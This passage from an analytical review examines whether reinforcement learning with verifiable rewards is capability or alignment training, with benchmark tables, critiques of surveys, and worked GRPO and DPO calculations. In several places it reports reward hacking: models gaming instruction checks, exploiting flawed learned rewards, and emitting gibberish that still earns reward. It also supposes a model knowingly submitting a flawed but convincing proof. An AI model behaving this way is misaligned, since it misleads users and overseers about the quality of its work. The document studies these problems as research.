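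| Baseline → trained model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | MMLU | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1-Zero | 39.2 → 71.0 | 59.1 → 73.3 | 36.2 → 50.0 | 90.2 → 95.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 59.1 → 71.5 | 36.2 → 65.9 | 90.2 → 97.3 | 88.5 → 90.8 | 42.0 → 49.2 |
| Magistral Small, start → after RL | 32.2 → 65.8 | 63.4 → 68.8 | 22.7 → 46.4 | 93.2 → 95.4 | – | – |
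| GPT-4o → o1 | 9.3 → 79.2 | 49.9 → 75.7 | 32.9 → 63.4 | 74.6 → 96.4 | 87.2 → 91.8 | 38.8 → 48.9 |

AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. None of these six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty or gives answers that people like, so the comparison couldn't have revealed any effect on alignment. It covers only the second of the two problems that Liu and colleagues set out.

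It is also a rough guide to how much reinforcement learning improves capability, because most of the baselines are not the same model before that training. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 is the weakest, because OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it made either model to show that reinforcement learning is the only difference between them. The gap also depends on which versions are compared. On AIME it is about 70 points here, but it was 62 in OpenAI's original announcement.

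DeepSeek-V3 is also a poor baseline because DeepSeek had already trained it with reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, that training included rule-based rewards for tasks with definite answers. R1-Zero started from a base model, and DeepSeek's before-and-after figures show a gain of 62 points on AIME, about twice the 32 points in this comparison. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the baseline therefore makes reinforcement learning look less effective than it was.

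R1's training combined verifiable rewards with supervised fine-tuning and preference-based rewards, so the difference between V3 and R1 can't be attributed entirely to verifiable rewards, or even to reinforcement learning.

Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral AI, comes closest to a proper test. Liu and colleagues compare its starting checkpoint with a version trained only by reinforcement learning, which scored roughly twice as high on AIME and LiveCodeBench. On the other two benchmarks, however, they label the baseline "+SFT", which suggests that it had undergone supervised fine-tuning and was no longer the starting checkpoint.

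Liu and colleagues calculate 20 gains from these scores, and 19 are correct. The exception is the largest, o1's improvement on AIME, which they give as 70.2 points, but 79.2 minus 9.3 is 69.9. This error is too small to affect any conclusion, and the choice of baselines matters far more.

Even a proper before-and-after comparison does not establish what kind of improvement it measured. Wang and colleagues ran one with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Training on 1,209 problems with a reward for correct answers raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Repeating the training with a reward for any final answer the verifier could find, right or wrong, raised the score from 36.0% to 65.0%.

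A reward for formatting was enough to produce 29 of the 37.6 points gained. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 answers had a final result in the required box, and many ended in repeated text. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from the model learning to finish its answers and put the result where the instructions said, which is closer to following directions than to doing mathematics. The remaining gain was still substantial, and the proportion would differ for other models because this one was unusually prone to repetition. Researchers also dispute whether such gains reflect new abilities.

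### A misdescription of RLVR

In their survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal write that RLVR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.8% to 72.5% with just one positive example. They credit this result to Wang and colleagues' paper on training with one example.

The paper doesn't support the figure. In its October 2025 version, Wang and colleagues test small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on six mathematics benchmarks and two sets of school science questions. They don't test GPT-3.5 or use GSM8K. The experiment would also have been hard to run on GPT-3.5, because RLVR changes a model's weights and OpenAI had not released them. The numbers may come from an earlier version or a different paper. The main result Wang and colleagues report is a larger gain, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500 with one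 training example.

Srivastava and Aggarwal describe RLVR as "step-wise" in both their introduction and their table comparing methods. Both times they cite Wang and colleagues, who rewarded only the final answer. In the table, they also list RLVR as using no reference model, the fixed copy needed for a drift penalty, but Wang and colleagues included a drift penalty by default.

Srivastava and Aggarwal write that RLVR doubled accuracy with "one verified trajectory per problem". The doubling is about right, but the single example was a problem with its answer, not a worked solution. The model generated more than a million of its own attempts at that problem.

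A final-answer reward depends little on the reasoning steps, as the later part of that training shows. After about 1,400 training steps, the model's answers to the sail problem began to deteriorate. By step 1,860 it was mixing the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible text in several languages, but it still earned the reward because it reached the expected answer. A reward for each reasoning step would have penalized the nonsense. On new problems the model's reasoning remained readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at that point.

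The capability view does not depend on the step-wise description, since models became better at mathematics either way. The error in that description matters because it suggests that RLVR trains models to reason soundly and readably. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that developers of the leading models of 2025 designed their training to reward "transparent and verifiable chains of thought". Their section on outcome-based training is more accurate and acknowledges that the explanations can still be opaque or convoluted.

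### Truthfulness and instruction following

Some evidence in Srivastava and Aggarwal's comparison of finished models doesn't fit their division. They rank seven open models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids false or misleading statements. Tülu 3, trained first with DPO and then with RLVR, comes second with 63.8%. It also comes second on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges how helpful the answers are. Srivastava and Aggarwal suggest that verifiable rewards may have made the model more truthful by rewarding factual accuracy directly.

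If Srivastava and Aggarwal are right, RLVR improved a quality that most people would count as alignment. But their explanation is doubtful because Tülu 3's verifiers did not check general facts about the world. The seven models also differ in size, pretraining and data, and the paper gives no scores for Tülu 3 just before its RLVR stage. Tülu 3's good results could come from DPO, the Llama model it was built on, or something else.

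Tülu 3 does worse on a third test, MT-Bench, which scores longer conversations, placing fifth of seven. These rankings are too loose to count against the capability view, but they include the kind of measurement that Liu and colleagues' comparison lacks. A useful test would measure one model's problem solving and conduct before and after training it with verifiable rewards alone.

### What the view leaves out

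Zhang and colleagues end with nine directions for future research, including continual learning, memory, more efficient reasoning, reinforcement learning during pretraining, and scientific discovery. None is about safety or alignment. One of them, reasoning in "latent space", would have models do some of their thinking in internal numerical states instead of words, so people would have less to read when trying to learn how a model reached its answer.

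The lack of attention to safety is a notable gap in a survey meant to help scale reinforcement learning toward artificial superintelligence. But a survey of how to train reasoning models doesn't have to cover how to make them safe, and leaving the topic out doesn't imply that it is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues do discuss reward hacking, though mainly as a threat to reliable training.

The reply works well for a single survey. It works less well if many authors class RLVR as a capability technique and therefore leave its effects on a model's conduct for others to study, because then nobody collects the evidence that could show whether the classification is right. But the capability view does not require this neglect. Srivastava and Aggarwal also hold that view, and their chapter on challenges covers reward hacking, biased feedback, and models that appear aligned while concealing other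 behavior.

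## The view that all reward-based post-training is alignment

Other surveys use "alignment" for reinforcement learning of every kind, including training on mathematics and code. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Towards Large Reasoning Models* in January, the month DeepSeek released R1. Their background chapter covers pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment in the usual order. Under "Alignment" they describe RLHF and DPO, and give the stage's goal as safety and controllability. In the same passage they write that reinforcement learning for reasoning "precisely corresponds to the final alignment stage" of ordinary training. They call alignment-based post-training the most critical step in stimulating a model's reasoning.

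Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Their chart of "post-training alignment methods" has branches for mathematics, code and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as operating a device). They count GRPO among alignment procedures and describe rewarding a model for useful search queries as model alignment.

### Inferring a reward from what people do

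In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) offer the most developed theory behind the broad usage of "alignment". They use "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably to mean optimizing a pretrained model with the aim of "gaining specific capabilities".

They begin by describing text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The effect of each action is known exactly, because the token is added to the end of the text. For example, choosing "is" and then "blue" after "The color of the sky" produces "The color of the sky is blue". Only the reward is missing, because a sentence has no built-in score like the win or loss at the end of a game of Go.

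Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behavior. Sun and van der Schaar mention ALVINN, an early self-driving system that imitated human drivers because good driving is hard to write down as a formula. An inverse approach would use recordings of those drivers to estimate what they were trying to achieve, then train the car to achieve it.

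A known weakness of imitation alone is that one early mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrations never covered, where further mistakes become more likely. If the imitator errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the bound on its total mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. If it can practise with an expert correcting it in the situations it reaches, the bound grows only with Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

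RLHF fits this scheme well. The labelers' comparisons are the behavior, the Bradley-Terry formula is the assumption that links their choices to scores, and the reward model is the inferred reward. DPO makes the same inference implicitly.

Demonstrations can also supply a reward. In one method that Sun and van der Schaar describe, a second network learns to tell human demonstrations from the model's own answers. If D is its estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration, the reward is

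r = log D − log(1 − D)

An answer gets a reward of 0 if the network puts the probability that it is a demonstration at 50%, and about 2.2 if the probability is 90%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes a related measure of the gap between the model and the demonstrators. Nearly all post-training can therefore count as learning what people want from what they do, although the same behavior always fits more than one account of what they want. For example, labelers who keep choosing longer answers may value detail or mistake length for quality, and their choices alone would not show which.

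Mathematics fits this view less well. Sun and van der Schaar argue that even here no oracle supplies the correct answers, so developers have to construct the reward from data. Somebody does have to compile the answer key, and the key for the sail problem was wrong. But comparing an answer with a key doesn't involve inferring anyone's goals. In their own table of problem types, they classify a task with a given reward and no record of human behavior as ordinary reinforcement learning, and RLVR is closer to that than to inverse reinforcement learning. They later acknowledge that RLVR departs from RLHF and needs no neural reward model.

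At one point they write of aligning models with "user intention or factual correctness". These are different targets, and inverse reinforcement learning is mainly a theory of user intention.

### Why rewarding correctness might be alignment

A better argument for calling all reward-based post-training "alignment" is that a base model learned to continue text containing many bad proofs and faulty programs. It may therefore write a plausible but wrong proof even when it could write a correct one. That isn't what a user who asks for a proof wants, and rewarding correct answers should fix it.

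OpenAI researchers documented this kind of failure years before anyone used the name RLVR. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave their programming model, Codex, 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were either correct or contained subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

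Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than inability. They defined a model as misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. Codex wrote better code after correct examples, so it met the first condition. They assumed it met the second, reasoning that a little extra training would teach it to recognize the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply confused the model, because its training data was full of similar code.

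By this standard, rewarding code that passes its tests is alignment training whenever the model could already have written that code. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback in which labelers use automated tests to help them judge whether code is correct and helpful. They held that a fully aligned coding model would always write the best code it could.

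However, the definition covers only part of what the surveys call alignment. If a model lacked the ability to solve a problem before training, its failure was not misalignment, and teaching it the solution adds a capability. Whether training on competition mathematics is alignment therefore depends on how much of the skill the model already had. None of the surveys makes this a condition for using the word "alignment".

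### Instructions that a program can check

The broad use of "alignment" is most convincing for requests such as "answer in under 100 words". The user sets the limit, a program can count the words, and a 300-word answer clearly does not meet the request.

Models that break such instructions can often follow them. *VerIF* (2025) tested Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. Allowing 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one raised the success rate by more than 20%. Some of the extra successes must be luck, since a model whose responses vary in length will sometimes stay under a limit by accident. Still, the result suggests that the models failed partly because they were inconsistent, the kind of failure that Chen's team called misalignment.

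Even so, a response can pass the check without giving the user what they wanted. For example, "I don't know" satisfies a 100-word limit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three matched pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family, each with one model from the DPO stage and one from the RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the RLVR model satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, although three pairs from one family are a small sample. Many published scores would not reflect the decline, because the standard tests mainly measure whether the answer meets the constraint.

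In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of common ones. A model can learn to respect word limits without becoming generally more attentive to what people ask. Pyatkin and colleagues also acknowledge that many constraints set by real users are hard to check, and that the checkable ones can seem contrived.

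Rewards for correct mathematics do even less for instruction following. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) trained several Qwen models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one after the other. The models became better at reasoning, but none of these methods improved their instruction following, and overall it got worse. If a user asks for a one-paragraph solution, for example, a model trained this way may be more likely to solve the problem but less likely to keep to one paragraph. Rewarding correctness improves one thing that people usually want, but these results count against the idea that it makes a model do what people ask in general.

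### Being able and meaning well

If every improvement that users want counts as alignment, the word no longer distinguishes a capable model from a well-intentioned one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) drew this distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* by defining an AI as aligned with a person if it is "trying to do" what that person wants.

Christiano's definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this idea "intent alignment", which distinguishes it from broader ones.

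The difference matters to the user who wants a proof. One model might try to prove the theorem and make an honest mistake, while another might recognize that its proof fails and submit it anyway because it looks convincing. A reliable verifier would give both proofs a zero, so the scores would not show which model had tried to help. If both models later learned to write correct proofs, both would get full marks.

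Christiano also warns against assuming that a system's motives match the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally try to maximize their number of descendants. This is a difficulty for a theory that treats alignment as finding the right reward, because even if developers recovered exactly the reward people had in mind, they would still need to find out what the trained model was trying to do.

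One reply is that the distinction between alignment and capability doesn't hold in practice. In *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the questioner points out that programmers want a chess program to win, so one that wins more often would be both more capable and better aligned with their intentions. The response is to judge alignment by what the system is trying to do. A weak chess program and a strong one can then be equally aligned, since both are trying to win.

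The questioner then argues that faster chips also improve alignment, since GPT-4's answers are closer to what users want than GPT-3's mainly because OpenAI used more computing power. This follows if alignment is defined broadly as giving users what they want. But few people would call chip manufacturing an alignment technique, which is a good reason to want a narrower definition.

Christiano calls the definition of intent alignment "extremely imprecise", partly because it's unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system, and accepts that a broader definition would be defensible. Chen and colleagues started from the same idea but had to replace intentions with things they could observe, such as whether a model could write better code. Survey authors who need to sort hundreds of papers understandably prefer measurable results, but a model's score on a mathematics test provides very little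 evidence about its intentions.

### The earlier argument about RLHF

Researchers had already disagreed about whether RLHF itself was alignment or capability work. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) questioned whether learning users' preferences was clearly a safety technique. When people compare summaries, answers or programs, they tend to prefer the work of a smarter model. Training on these preferences, which researchers often presented as "human values", could therefore amount to making the model more intelligent.

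Hendrycks and Mazeika base this on an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. Someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They propose that safety researchers measure general capability alongside safety, and claim progress only when safety improves relative to capability. They are wary even of work on truthfulness, because a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. They recommend working on honesty and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. By their standard, rewarding correct answers in mathematics is capability work, regardless of what users think of the results.

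Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, argued instead that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He said researchers needed a working version of this before they could study its failures or build something better. Chen and colleagues similarly wrote that RLHF had improved models' alignment and, as a consequence, their performance.

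Much of the argument was about how useful RLHF had made language models. Critics thought it was largely responsible for the success of ChatGPT, which drew money and competitors into AI development. Christiano thought RLHF had only a modest effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

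The two sides were closer on what to call the work. Neither thought that using human preferences, as RLHF does, was enough to make research count as alignment research. Christiano wanted each project to show that it addressed an important failure, while Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted evidence of a safety gain beyond what greater capability would bring.

### An inherited label

The surveys that use the term broadly mostly skip this question. Hao and colleagues put reasoning under alignment because developers use reinforcement learning last, and the last stage of training was already called alignment. The grouping was natural at the time. Researchers working on reasoning had borrowed PPO from RLHF, and for one large dataset, people had marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The same kind of annotator could do this work and supply preferences.

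But the shared label also makes it less clear what results show. Hao and colleagues write that one variant of DPO strengthens a model's reasoning "particularly in tasks such as sentiment control, toxicity reduction, and summarization". These tasks are poor evidence of better reasoning because none of them mainly tests it. The variant may well help with reasoning, and they report gains in mathematics elsewhere.

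Jiang and colleagues don't define alignment in their main text. They describe reinforcement learning as optimizing a reward from "human or automated preference feedback" and cite the DeepSeek-R1 report as an example, although R1's accuracy reward involves no preferences. The phrase "preference feedback" seems to be left over from RLHF.

They do give a mathematical reason for treating post-training as one subject. Supervised fine-tuning, they explain, can be rewritten as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

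r = 1 / π(y|x) if the answer y matches the demonstration, and 0 otherwise

Supervised fine-tuning can be written as reinforcement learning in which the model earns a reward only for reproducing the demonstrated answer, and a larger one if that answer was improbable. Most post-training then has the same form as RLHF. This is a good reason to study the methods together, since a technique that helps one may help another. It doesn't justify calling them all alignment, because the same formula applies to any reward, including one for behavior that nobody wants.

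Sun and van der Schaar are the most open about their choice of words, since they say at the start that they will use alignment to mean post-training. But they don't keep to this definition. They later write that alignment is about making a machine's behavior consistent with the real world and its implicit objectives, and with "actual human goals". Elsewhere they suggest that RLVR may work largely through a model's "alignment with effective response formats". In the first sense, a higher mathematics score after post-training counts as alignment. In the second, someone would have to show that the model had come closer to what people want. In the third, the model may only have learned how to lay out an answer.

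## The view that the method is neutral and the reward decides

Several surveys and papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a training algorithm has no purpose until developers choose the reward. On this view, the algorithm only makes some answers more probable and others less, so the same code could train arithmetic with one reward and politeness with another. Calling RLVR a capability technique or an alignment technique, by contrast, assumes that the method itself has a purpose.

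None of the surveys argues for this position at length. It follows mainly from how they present the mathematics. The rewritten survey by Wang and colleagues goes furthest, treating pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and RLVR as cases of a single formula. In a passage on GRPO, they write that "different objectives can be pursued through the choice of reward signal".

### One formula for four kinds of training

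The formula describes how a batch of text changes a model:

update = average over prompts x and answers y of (1/|y|) · Σₜ w(x, y, t) · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and yₜ is the token at position t. The model gives this token with probability π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) after the prompt x and the earlier tokens. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that makes the quantity after it rise fastest. The weight w, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient coefficient, sets how far to move. A positive weight makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero has no effect.

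Developers therefore have three things to choose: where the prompts come from, where the answers come from, and the weight on each token. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are demonstrations and

w = 1

for every token. Pretraining uses the same weight on ordinary text. The model imitates everything equally, so the only judgment of quality comes from whoever selected the text.

For GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the weight is

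w = c · ρ · A + β · (π₀/π − 1)

A is the answer's advantage, its reward compared with the rest of the group. ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The switch c drops from 1 to 0 once ρ passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favors. The last term is the drift penalty, where π₀ is the token's probability under the starting model. If the model now gives a token twice its original probability, this term equals −β/2 and pulls the probability back down. At the first update, ρ and c are both 1 and the model has not drifted, so the weight is A.

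DPO uses pairs of answers, and the weight is

w = +β · σ(r⁻ − r⁺) for the preferred answer, and −β · σ(r⁻ − r⁺) for the rejected one

r⁺ and r⁻ are the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, which DPO calculates from how far the model has moved from its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Between imitation and GRPO lies rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model trains only on those of its own answers that turned out to be correct:

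| Method | Where the answers come from | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model's own attempts | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| GRPO | Groups of the model's own attempts | The advantage, with limits on change |
| DPO | Usually a stored set of pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the rejected one |

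If the model keeps writing new attempts as it improves, the method in the second row is the same as REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 or 0. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers can therefore be the same calculation as training it with a verifier.

RLHF and RLVR do not need separate table rows because, with GRPO, their formulas differ only in the rewards used to compute the advantage.

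Other researchers have unified the methods in different ways. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from one objective, which is to succeed as often as possible while staying close to a set of demonstrations. Lan, in *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* (2026), relates the reinforcement-learning algorithms to one another through the policy gradient theorem, the general result behind them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also includes pretraining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so reinforcement learning, like pretraining, can be described as making certain outputs more likely.

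### Preference scores in GRPO

Suppose a model explains opportunity cost four times, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the explanations 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0. The squared differences from the mean are 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.375, so the standard deviation is about 0.61.

| Explanation | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
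| First | 2.0 | +1.0 | +1.63 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

Training makes the first explanation more probable and the last two less probable. It has no direct effect on the second, whose reward is exactly the group average. When a verifier accepted one of four answers to the prime-number question, the same calculation gave +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The algorithm uses both sets of numbers in the same way, although one comes from preferences and the other from checking arithmetic.

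This is the best evidence for the neutral view, and it matches the history of GRPO. Shao and colleagues introduced the algorithm with a learned reward model, and DeepSeek made it famous by using it with verifiers.

The arithmetic also shows a limit to the method's neutrality. If the scores had been 2.000, 1.990, 1.985 and 1.985, the advantages would have been the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the first set of scores implies that 82% of people would prefer the best explanation to the worst, and the second implies that only 50.4% would, yet GRPO reinforces the best explanation equally strongly in both cases.

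A verifier that awards only 1 or 0 never produces such near-ties, so dividing by the standard deviation carries this risk with a learned reward but not with a simple verifier. Developers can avoid the risk with RLOO, an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others and leaves out the division. The best explanation would then have an advantage of 1.33 with the first set of scores and 0.013 with the second. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3 also left out the division, but they did so because it exaggerates the few results that differ on questions that are far too easy or too hard.

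### A preference pair in DPO

The weight DPO gives a pair of answers depends on how well the model already separates them. In an example with β = 0.1, training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 0.5. The preferred answer is then about 1.65 times as probable as it was under the starting model, and the rejected answer about 0.61 times as probable.

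The implied rewards are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. Their difference, r⁻ − r⁺, is −0.10, and σ(−0.10) is about 0.475. Multiplying by β gives a weight of about 0.0475. Each token's weight is +0.0475 in the preferred answer and −0.0475 in the rejected one.

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the weight is 0.05. The weight would fall to about 0.002 if the log-ratios reached +20 and −20, and rise to about 0.098 if the model moved equally far in the wrong direction. DPO therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and has little effect on pairs that it has already separated correctly.

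DPO doesn't fit the general form quite as neatly as Wang and colleagues suggest. Its loss uses the probability of the whole answer, so its gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens, whereas the general form averages them. To match exactly, the weight would have to be multiplied by the answer's length, giving 4.75 for an answer of 100 tokens. This doesn't affect the main point, which is that the weight is the same whether a labeler, another model or a unit test picked the better answer.

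### Sorting methods by their rewards

Wu (2025) organizes the survey *Sailing by the Stars* around the reward. The version published in November 2025 is titled *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*. Wu describes every method in three parts: a language model writes an answer, something evaluates it, and a "learning strategy" uses the evaluation. The evaluator can be a person's stated preferences, a trained model, a fixed rule, a reference work such as Wikipedia, or a tool such as a compiler.

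This scheme includes methods that involve no training, so the model's parameters stay the same. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. In reward-guided decoding, the reward scores partial answers and influences which token or step comes next. Because the same reward can be used to train a model or to choose among its answers, Wu has good grounds for treating the reward as separate from the algorithm.

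Wu's examples also depart from the usual pairings of method and reward. In one project, researchers checked whether Wikipedia supported a model's statements, built preference pairs from the results, and used DPO to make the model more accurate. Others trained programming models on unit-test results, using REINFORCE or PPO, the algorithm best known from RLHF.

Wu nevertheless conflates an algorithm with a reward in one place. Wu classes GRPO as "model-free", on the grounds that it uses handwritten rules, and says it avoids both PPO's reward model and its value model. GRPO removes only the value model. Wu was probably thinking of DeepSeek-R1, whose rewards for reasoning did come from rules.

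Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates the two more carefully. Lambert compares REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO, GRPO and several newer algorithms, noting that they share the same basic gradient and that each can use either a learned reward model or verifiable rewards. But Lambert still treats the stages of training as distinct. Lambert writes that RLHF is "now just one piece of post-training", which the book divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and RLVR. Preference fine-tuning mostly affects style and qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in capability, while RLVR improves performance where a program can check the result.

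Lambert treats the algorithms as neutral but still gives each stage a characteristic use. This position is easier to defend than the claim that the reward decides everything, because it allows that the data and the order of the stages may also matter.

The book also mentions a detail of Tülu 3 that helps test this view. For their RLVR stage, the Tülu 3 developers initialized PPO's value model from a reward model trained on preferences, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. The run therefore drew on preference data even though its rewards came from a program. In theory, this should not change what the model is optimized for. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being judged.

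### Changing the reward

If the reward decides what training does, changing it should change the result even when the algorithm stays the same. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence of this. The researchers trained models on tasks that a program can check, on tasks that it can't, or on both. Training on only one kind helped little with the other and sometimes made the model worse at it. A model trained on one kind improved significantly when they continued training it on the other.

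The neutral view predicts these results, but the tasks changed along with the rewards. A model trained only on mathematics might improve little at conversation, whatever the source of its rewards.

Developers have also pursued safety by adding to the reward without changing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers broke their safety policy into simple true-or-false statements about an answer. A language model judged whether each statement was true, and the researchers combined the judgments in a weighted sum of 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse gently or refuse firmly. They added this sum to the score from an ordinary reward model, and PPO optimized the total as it would any other reward.

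*Euston* (2026) uses a reward computed by a program for a purpose many people would call alignment: reducing mathematical sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with false mathematical claims. The training data has 3,026 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, and GRPO training gives a reward of 1 only if the model's final verdict matches the label. A model that rejected every statement would be right only half the time. Surveys often class verifiers under capability and preferences under alignment, and this experiment doesn't fit that division.

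### How different rewards go wrong

A reward of 1 has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from a reward model or a program. But the two rewards don't deserve the same trust, and the reasons for doubting them differ.

Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first preference model and used the second as an independent check. The two scores rose together at first, but at high rewards the first preference model scored the language model's answers higher than the second did. Larger preference models were much more robust to this problem, but any preference model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers drift away from the data the preference model was trained on.

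Google researchers tried to avoid this by replacing the separate reward model with a general language model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Human judges preferred the results to those from a reward model trained on AI-generated comparisons. The general model doesn't become outdated in the same way, but its scores can still favor certain kinds of answers, which the model being trained learns to produce.

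A verifier's mistakes don't grow with training in this way. An error in an answer key stays the same throughout training, although a model may get better at finding weak tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) connects this difference to how long training remains useful. Earlier projects often stalled when models exploited errors in learned rewards, while DeepSeek-R1, with rule-based rewards, kept improving past 8,000 steps. The comparison is loose because the projects also differed in models and computing budgets.

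*Euston* illustrates the trade-off that developers make. Its reward involves no judge, so a model can't raise its score by flattering one, but the reward also lacks the nuance that a judge might have provided. A model that guesses the right verdict gets the same reward as one that finds the flaw in a false statement, and with two possible verdicts, guesses are often right.

Preferences can also be circular, which correctness can't be. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score per answer can represent this cycle. A reward model fitted to these choices would give all three answers the same score, and GRPO would learn nothing from these answers, even though a two-thirds majority prefers one answer in each pair.

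Some researchers therefore replace the score with a contest between models, in a family of methods called Nash learning. The model learns to produce answers that people would choose over a rival's, which requires no fixed ranking. Wang and colleagues include these methods in their survey. The view that "the reward decides" assumes that a number for each answer can express what people want, and these methods don't rely on that assumption.

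### Stored answers and fresh ones

The source of the answers can matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, DPO with newly written answers performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than ordinary DPO on a stored set of answers. A compromise, in which the model that wrote the answers was updated only occasionally, came close to the versions with fully fresh answers.

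The DPO formula is the same in all of these versions, so Wang and colleagues put DPO with new answers in the same chapter as RLHF and give DPO with stored pairs its own chapter.

Training on fresher answers, meaning those from a more recent version of the model, is not always better. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO on answers from the current model with GRPO on answers from an earlier version. Training on the older answers worked equally well or significantly better. This result is compatible with evidence favoring fresher answers if the answers need to come from a reasonably recent version of the model, but not necessarily the latest. Lambert says that most reinforcement learning on language models already uses slightly outdated answers, because developers generate answers on some machines while updating the model on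 others.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, object to comparing methods mainly by their formulas. They divide the field by whether a model learns from its own answers or from outside ones. A model's own answers reveal the mistakes it actually makes, while outside answers can show it something it would hardly ever produce.

The difference is large for hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO uses groups of eight. Fewer than one group in a thousand will contain a correct answer, and the model will learn nothing from the rest. A demonstration of the solution has a weight of 1 from the first step.

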